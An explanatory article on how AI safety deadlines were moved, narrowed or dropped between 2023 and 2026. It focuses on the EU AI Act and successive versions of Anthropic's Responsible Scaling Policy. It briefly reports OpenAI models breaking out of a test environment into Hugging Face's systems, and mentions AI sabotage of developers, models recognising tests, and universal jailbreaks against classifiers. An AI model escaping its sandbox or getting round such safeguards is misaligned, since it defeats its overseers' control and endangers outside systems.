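# Postponed AI safety and regulatory deadlines, 2023 to 2025

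## What an AI safety deadline is and how it can be loosened

An AI safety deadline is a point by which a company or government has committed to put a protection against the dangers of artificial intelligence in place. The protection may be a security measure, a published plan, a technical standard or a legal duty. Between 2023 and 2025, AI developers and governments set many such deadlines, and they later moved, narrowed or dropped a fair share of them. Most of the deadlines concerned paperwork or precautions, but a few required the developer to stop training its next model if the protection was not ready in time. Training is the long and expensive computation that gives a model its abilities.

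Many of these deadlines sit either in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves or in the European Union's AI Act.

A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out which safeguards a developer will apply if its most advanced ("frontier") models have dangerous capabilities. The research nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. These policies aim to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier models at an acceptable level, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies within a few months. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an if-then commitment: if a model passes a capability threshold, such as biological knowledge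 that could help someone make a weapon, the company applies a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic calls these numbered sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the highest it has activated is ASL-3, in May 2025. Earlier versions of the policy also included a pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

The AI Act is a statute that has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties phase in on fixed dates. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists bans on certain practices from February 2025, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and a general date of application of 2 August 2026. The strict duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which can qualify because of their use (Annex III of the Act lists the uses) or because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). Companies that follow a harmonised standard,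 a technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, are legally presumed to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties govern what companies may sell and use in Europe, so a developer may still train a system that fails them but may not put it on the market.

### The parts of a halt clause

A deadline-based halt provision is a rule that stops AI training or deployment if a developer has not met a stated condition by a set date or before a set event. For example, a hypothetical rule might require a developer to stop before training a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, unless safeguards are in place to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

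In this clause, the trigger is capability C, the deadline is the start of training, and the required action is to put S in place. The default outcome is what happens automatically if nobody acts by the deadline; in this case, training stops. The last part, which is often missing from the text, is who may amend the clause and how.

The trigger is hard to write because capability C belongs to a model that does not exist yet, so nobody can test for it before training begins. The developer has to forecast from earlier models, or test the new one partway through training and stop training if the result is bad. METR notes that companies typically plan to run tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Tests after deployment come too late for a clause about training.

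The tests may also be inconclusive. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a longer trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The invented clause does not require anyone to take this cautious approach when it is unclear whether the trigger has been met.

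Of the five parts, the default outcome probably matters most. Under the clause above, training stops if S is not ready and the company's board does nothing. If the clause instead said that the board "will consider whether to continue", the trigger, deadline and required action would be the same, but training would continue unless the board acted to stop it.

### Three kinds of deadline

A calendar deadline is a date, such as 2 August 2026, so everyone knows when it will arrive and whether it has passed. But it arrives whether or not the preparations are finished, which gives people who are behind schedule a defensible reason to ask for more time.

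An event deadline arrives when a specified event happens, as in "before training a model that reaches this capability". It suits a technology whose pace nobody can predict, because the safeguard is due when the danger arises. Its weakness is that the developer usually both controls the event and judges whether it has occurred.

Some obligations come due repeatedly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A late report is embarrassing but rarely a major event, and another is always due soon, so this kind of obligation is more likely to weaken gradually than to be broken outright.

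A law can combine a condition with a fixed date. For example, a duty might take effect once the relevant technical standard is ready, or on 1 January 2028 at the latest. That date is a backstop, when the duty takes effect even if the condition has not been met. Without a backstop, a delay in writing the standard can postpone the duty indefinitely.

### Seven ways to loosen a commitment

Suppose a developer has promised to get an outside security audit by 1 June, before it trains any model with capability C, and to stop training if it has no audit by then. The examples below are all invented.

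| Way of loosening | Example | Part of the clause that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the date | 1 June passes without an audit, and training goes on | None |
| Moving the date | In May the developer changes 1 June to 1 December | Deadline |
| Narrowing what it must do | The developer's own staff may now carry out the audit | Required action |
| Redefining the trigger | C used to mean helping a trained biologist make a weapon, and now means helping a novice | Trigger |
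| Using an escape clause | A rival trains a similar model with no audit, and the policy lets the developer do likewise | None; the exception was there from the start |
| Making it non-binding | "Must obtain an audit" becomes "aims to obtain an audit" | Default outcome |
| Repealing it | The next version of the policy has no audit clause | All of them |

A moved date is the easiest of these to notice. Narrowing and redefinition can weaken a commitment as much without changing the date, and a reader who checks only the date will conclude that the developer kept its word. An escape clause lets a party relax its own commitment in stated circumstances, usually because a competitor has gone ahead, without breaching or amending it. Anyone judging such a promise has to ask from the start how likely those circumstances are.

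Amendments often combine several of these. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a milder one to "take measures to support" their understanding. It rewrote the definition of "safety component", which determines whether the AI inside certain products counts as high-risk, because legislators thought the old wording covered too much. But it also tightened the rules by adding bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

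When a party misses a deadline, the original text still stands, and anyone can compare it with what happened. Late in 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had still not done so. They were in default but could still publish one. When a party openly revises a deadline before it passes, a new promise replaces the old one, so there is no breach. The public gets a dated record of the change and often a statement of reasons that people can dispute. Openness is valuable, but an open revision can still remove more protection than a missed deadline does, as when one company completes a full audit two months late and another abolishes its audit on time and explains why. A party can also miss a deadline and then revise it. If the developer in the table lets 1 June pass and in July publishes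 a new version with a December date, it has still missed the June deadline.

### Who can change what

A company can change its own policy without any outsider's agreement, though it needs whatever sign-off its internal rules require. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says it will keep revising it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions from September 2023 onwards, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Frequent revision is not necessarily bad, since a policy written when chatbots were the state of the art would fit today's systems badly. But because the company can revise the policy alone, a halt clause in it binds the company only for as long as the company wants. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks, but the developers still write the contents.

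The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is an intergovernmental pledge in which 28 countries committed to cooperate on safe AI. Changing its text would require every signatory to agree, but any of them can ignore it because it is not a treaty and no court enforces it. Governments therefore have little reason to amend an old declaration when they can leave it alone and sign a different one at the next summit. Companies made the Seoul pledges at a meeting convened by governments, and each company could quietly let its own pledge lapse.

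A deadline set by statute is much harder to change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that approved postponing the high-risk duties, shows how much work this takes. The European Commission first had to make a formal proposal, which it did in 2025. The European Central Bank and two advisory committees gave opinions. Two parliamentary committees wrote a joint report, three more gave opinions, and Parliament adopted a first set of amendments on 26 March 2026. After negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, committed by letter on 13 May to accept the agreed text, and Parliament voted for it on 16 June. The European Union published the regulation on 24 July, with entry into force set for three days later because the matter was urgent.

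That was six days before 2 August, when the first of the high-risk duties would have applied. The legislators hurried because the duties would have taken effect if they had done nothing. Anyone who wanted a delay therefore had to win votes for it in public and give reasons. They succeeded, which shows that a demanding procedure and a strict default cannot preserve a deadline once enough lawmakers want to drop it. In the United States, a deadline set by executive order is even easier to remove, since a later president can revoke the order alone.

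### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known early call for a time-limited halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak.

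"Pause Giant AI Experiments" contains most parts of a halt clause. Its trigger was a system "more powerful than GPT-4", though the letter gave no way to measure power, and its deadline was immediate. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors were to check compliance. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter had no default outcome that would take effect if nobody acted. No company had agreed to anything, so training continued.

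The six months ended on 22 September 2023, and the Future of Life Institute marked the date with a call for regulation, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He pointed instead to government activity, citing President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results, the Bletchley Declaration, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is doubtful how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and none of the three measures stopped anyone from training a model. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed competition for the absence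 of a pause but still considered the letter a success because of the mainstream acceptance that followed.

The institute's next big appeal, in October 2025, had no end date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and strong public support (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). This avoids a problem with the six-month halt, which could have expired before the protocols were written. But the new halt might never end, because nobody has said who would certify the consensus.

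By 2026 the appeals were coming from inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less careful rivals. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown, and the heads of other large AI companies joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In November, however, a monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*). At the end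 of that month Amodei disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development as a result. Several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. When Nolan wrote about it in July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been met.

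## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month period named in the pause letter ended. Anthropic promised to stop unilaterally if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, rather than halt immediately. By May 2025 it had revised the policy three times, and two of the revisions loosened terms that were about to apply to its next model.

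### Version 1.0: tiers, tests and a duty to pause

The policy covers catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Its AI Safety Levels loosely follow the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level corresponds to a degree of danger and requires containment measures before the company trains or stores a model that dangerous, and deployment measures before anyone uses it, including Anthropic's own staff.

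| Level | Danger | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat | Experts try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model; automated monitoring |
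| ASL-4 | To be defined before training ASL-3 models | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2.

Anthropic wrote that adopting the tiers "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. If a test showed signs of ASL-3 and the containment measures were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and check whether the result was a false alarm. If it was, the company could write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances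 so that it could afford a pause.

This halt clause had a strong default outcome. Its weak point was that Anthropic ran the tests, judged which alarms were false and could amend the text. The board had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself to account.

Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 because it expected anything it wrote then to become outdated. It instead set a deadline tied to an event: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." Without those evaluations, a company with ASL-3 safeguards in place could not tell when they were no longer sufficient.

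### Effective compute and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if the rise came in the middle of training. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of calculation used to train a model and improvements in training methods. It is roughly the amount of calculation the model would have needed to reach its level of performance without those improvements.

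Suppose a new model takes twice as much computation as the last one, and better methods make each unit of computation worth twice as much. Effective compute has then risen fourfold, so a test is due. Nobody can observe the second factor directly, so Anthropic has to estimate it from performance, for example from how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this an open research question and said the company might switch to another measure.

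Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which danger begins. If the alarm threshold is A, danger begins at 6A. A model tested just below A passes, and the next test, just below 4A, sets off the alarm. Effective compute can then grow by a further factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue while staff finish the tests. If the buffer were threefold instead of sixfold, the model would already be dangerous at the second test. The scheme therefore depends on someone having established that the buffer is as large as the policy assumes.

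Version 1.0 set a numerical warning threshold for autonomy. It listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake copy of Anthropic's web service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

### Version 2.0: late tests and a looser method

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic reported in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that its first review of its own compliance had found a few failures to meet "the full letter" of the policy.

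Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after the three-month interval had ended. The delay was harmless, and the company says its staff used the extra days to get better performance from the model. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That argument is reasonable, but a three-day overrun would justify a few extra weeks, not three extra months, and a long interval becomes riskier as models improve faster.

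The new wording was also less definite. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months of improvements had accumulated, and run full tests if they had. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, pointed out that if Anthropic checked after five and a half months, no tests would be due, and if it next checked two months later, the full tests would start late. An Anthropic employee read the text as already requiring full tests at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was surely the intention and thought six months acceptable for now, but wanted the requirement made explicit in the policy.

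The buffer problem disclosed in the review was more serious than the three-day delay. In one area of risk, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Both shortcomings could let a model get closer to a danger threshold than its test results suggested. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were still far from the thresholds, and Stein-Perlman agreed that better technique would probably not have pushed them over. But the company had missed a requirement that it had used to calculate how often to test. It later dropped the requirement, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large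 a buffer should be.

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the buffer with a burden of proof on itself. Under version 1.0, the higher safeguards applied once a test had triggered. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was well short of a capability threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The new rule was stricter in that doubt counted against the company, but looser in that outsiders no longer had a preset score to check. It was also looser because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

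The autonomy trigger changed too. Passing half of the expert tasks no longer required ASL-3 safeguards. It became a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would run more tests and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. The new trigger was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic quantified the second part as two years of progress within a single year, measured at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period (4.2 from more computing power, times 2.8 from better algorithms, times 3 from improvements made after training), so two years of progress would be roughly a thousandfold increase. That is a far higher threshold than passing half of a list of tasks that take an expert a working day or less. Anthropic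 said it no longer believed that the original abilities warranted ASL-3. It may have been right, but in effect it redefined the trigger and made what remained of the old one non-binding.

Version 2.0 kept the duty to pause but added ways to avoid a pause. If a model required ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed. It would still not train an equally capable or stronger model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. A new footnote let the company lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix on this subject.

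Another promise lapsed with little notice. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it would publish a fuller list of its security measures after the release of a report on protecting model weights, led by researchers at the think tank RAND. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Stein-Perlman noted that the list had not appeared by October. Version 2.0 did not repeat the promise. Anthropic did publish a detailed account of the ASL-3 protections it planned to build, but labelled it non-binding.

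More broadly, Stein-Perlman complained that version 2.0 replaced specific measures with general standards, which left a great deal to the judgement of two executives. He later partly changed his mind and came to prefer commitments about what protections must achieve, because nobody yet knew which protections would work best and a promise to build particular ones could waste effort. He added that strong commitments of this kind need outside auditors. Version 2.0 provided for a yearly outside review, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not of whether its models were safe.

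### Version 2.1: the ASL-4 promise

By the spring of 2025, Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 tests was nearly due, but Version 2.0 of the policy had already weakened it by moving the deadline from training to release. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to have the tests ready before training went past the ASL-3 warning threshold. In Version 2.0, the ASL-4 thresholds were still "forthcoming", and Anthropic said it would check a model against them before deploying it.

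Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March. In the changelog, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to have the tests for the next level ready whenever it built models at a given level. It reasoned that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so sorting them into levels in advance adds needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, add any that the new safeguards would be too weak for, and check that the model was well short of those.

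Version 2.1 filled much of the gap. It added a threshold called CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), which a model crosses if it can bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. The older CBRN-3 threshold, which requires ASL-3 safeguards, concerns help for people with only a basic scientific education. Version 2.1 also split the threshold for automating AI research in two. It did not specify the safeguards for CBRN-4, but Anthropic said it expected them to be ASL-4 and would add details before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

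Few people noticed until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May. In an Obsolete article titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely then argued that the company had released a model at ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had covered both thresholds and warning-sign tests, and that the policy still lacked the tests.

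Lovely's original charge was too broad, but his narrower one holds up. Anthropic had defined the dangers, and it examined Opus 4 before release and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. But it had not set the tests in its policy beforehand. The promise was meant to ensure that it did, because a company can more easily fit tests to the result if it chooses them after building a model. Anthropic dropped the promise rather than missed it, since it was no longer in force when Opus 4 came out.

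Obsolete also reported that Anthropic had made the change quietly, but later clarified that a document linked from the company's version history did discuss it. In the summary on the web page itself, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the old commitment it replaced. Anthropic's labels could also confuse readers. In a later report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) referred to an "ASL-4 AI R&D capability threshold", although the lower of the two research thresholds in version 2.1 calls for ASL-3 security and a written case that the model's goals are not dangerous.

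Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic cannot change the policy at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. That procedure prevents careless changes, but everyone who votes is part of Anthropic. Obsolete also questioned the Trust's record. According to Time, the Trust was supposed to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, yet in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total.

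### Version 2.2: which insiders count

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote on its ASL-3 security standard. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights, including attempts by its own employees, and the footnote sets out which employees are an exception.

| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will do | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
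| Whom it need not stop | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who is "sophisticated" | No definition | Any insider with standing access to "systems that process model weights", or who "can request time-limited access" to them |

The old exception covered a highly skilled employee working for a foreign state. The new one depends on access, so an ordinary employee without special skill or foreign backing counts as sophisticated if the job involves the relevant computers. The policy still covers theft by employees who have no access to the weights, which is the easiest kind to prevent.

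The size of this change depends on how many people have such access, and the policy neither gives a number nor defines "systems that process model weights". In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to replace standing high-level access to weights with temporary access granted on request, so "can request time-limited access" might describe a large share of the technical staff. The exception could also weaken the defence against outsiders, because criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that cannot stop a dishonest engineer may also be unable to stop a hacker using a stolen account.

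The changelog for version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defends the change by arguing that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of amateurs using an unguarded model. They are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through a stolen copy. Only a few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. At the lower research threshold, the main worry is that an AI system sabotages the company from inside, which requires no theft.

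The argument about biological weapons is fairly good, so long as the thief doesn't share the stolen model. If the thief sold or leaked it, amateurs would have a model without safeguards. The argument about research is weaker. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would be extremely valuable to a rival developer or a foreign government, and ASL-3 security has to be enough to protect every model from that point up to the next threshold, where AI progress has doubled in speed.

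The timing of the change aroused more suspicion than the reasoning behind it. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 on 22 May, which was eight days after the company changed the footnote. Critics inferred that Anthropic's controls met the new standard but not the old one, and that it might therefore have been briefly in breach. No public evidence settles the matter, and Anthropic could have complied in the meantime through interim measures. The texts do show that the company narrowed a requirement just before it had to meet it. It did so openly, posting a marked-up copy on its website, though it called the revision minor.

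### The ASL-3 protections

Anthropic did build and activate the AI Safety Level 3 protections, even if the standard had been weakened by then. Its teams were already developing them in October 2024, when the company reported that many of the security measures were in place. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. After its launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed they were needed, so that it would be ready in time and gain practice. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of those tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike any model they had tried before.

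Anthropic called the activation of ASL-3 precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and it said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model. Its policy left it less choice than "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and since version 2.0 of the policy, that doubt had counted as crossing the threshold. The burden-of-proof rule therefore worked as intended, in a case where waiting for conclusive tests would have meant releasing the model with weaker safeguards.

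The main protection against misuse is a set of separate AI models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that read what users ask and what Claude answers, and block the exchange if it would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic listed forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitors look for attacks the classifiers missed, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks. These testers found a few that might have worked, and the company says it found effective remedies. In 2023 it had promised not to release an ASL-3 model until expert attackers tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help. The standard in force by 2025 required only that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently, which is looser but probably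 more achievable.

Anthropic reported having more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One requires two people to authorise access, which offers some defence against a lone insider, a threat the footnote had just put out of scope. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. If the weights filled one terabyte (an invented figure), stealing them would take less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and listed sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on.

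The classifiers, the background monitoring and many of the security controls match plans Anthropic published in October 2024. Those plans were explicitly non-binding, yet the company kept to them better than to its formal promises about the buffer and ASL-4. It is hard to know how much of this work the policy caused, since Anthropic also had commercial reasons to protect its weights from theft. But the policy did require a named set of safeguards for the release of a more dangerous model, and the company switched them on before it had established that a model needed them. Because the safeguards were ready when Opus 4 launched, the launch did not test the duty to pause.

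## Anthropic drops its pause pledge and adopts dated goals, 2026

By the start of 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the next threshold in its policy. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February the company replaced the entire policy. Under version 3.0, training no longer has to wait for safeguards, except in a few situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

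### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic had kept its pause pledge in every earlier revision of the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which meant the company had to pause if those measures were late. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this rule with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of the measures in the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

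| Ability of the AI system | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; recommend policies for early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |
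| Could sabotage its developer, or the training of later models, in ways that make a global catastrophe likelier | Report on the system's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the system will not do so |
| Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests, better attack testing, reports with outside review | A strong argument that not even a top-tier state or a malicious insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

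In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between plan and recommendation is much wider in the last row, where the company plans research and monitoring but recommends something close to proof of safety. The recommendations call for arguments because Anthropic had come to regard fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". Developers can adapt an argument to new threats, but outsiders will find it harder to grade as a pass or a fail, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what a good one looks like.

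Anthropic kept much of the earlier policy's structure, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, the yearly outside review, the procedure for amending the policy and a channel for employees to report breaches. It still uses AI Safety Levels as names for the protections already in use, but no longer defines future levels in advance.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, the company must describe what its models can do and how it protects them, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", meaning that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must then also set out how its protections compare with its competitors'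 and what it has done to press for regulation. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The first report came out with version 3.0. Another, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in August and has a section on the weaknesses of its own argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

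The other new requirement is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. If it misses a goal, training continues, but the company must discuss the failure in its next Risk Report.

### The escape clause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's pledge had always allowed some exception. Version 1.0 let the company loosen the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". The example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as it could.

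The footnote that Anthropic added in October 2024 set a much lower bar. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and at serious risk to the world. This applied even without a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its requirements in that situation would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the total risk openly and urge the US government to regulate.

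In version 3.0, an appendix replaces the footnote. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has built or will soon build a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also commits to try to match any competitor's better safeguard that would cost it no more, but it does not promise to delay while it does so.

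This reversed the default when Anthropic is unsure about a rival, from restraint to carrying on. If Anthropic were two months ahead of a rival whose safeguards nobody outside could judge, the 2024 footnote would have held it to its own requirements unless it concluded that the rival was going ahead without equivalent ones. Under the appendix, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic could show neither that the rival was far behind nor that the rival was safe. Frontier developers are usually close together and know little about one another's safeguards, so the appendix will probably rarely require a delay.

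### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it made explicit that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. This may be sincere, but it describes an attitude, so Anthropic could not breach it.

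Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if it spares a well-funded team from having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

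The most consequential edits concerned the threshold for automated AI research, because it also defines a highly capable model and so determines when the promises in the appendix can apply. Version 3.0 kept the 2024 standard of two years' progress in one. Under version 3.4, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. If effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold a year, a doubled pace would mean growth of about 81-fold.

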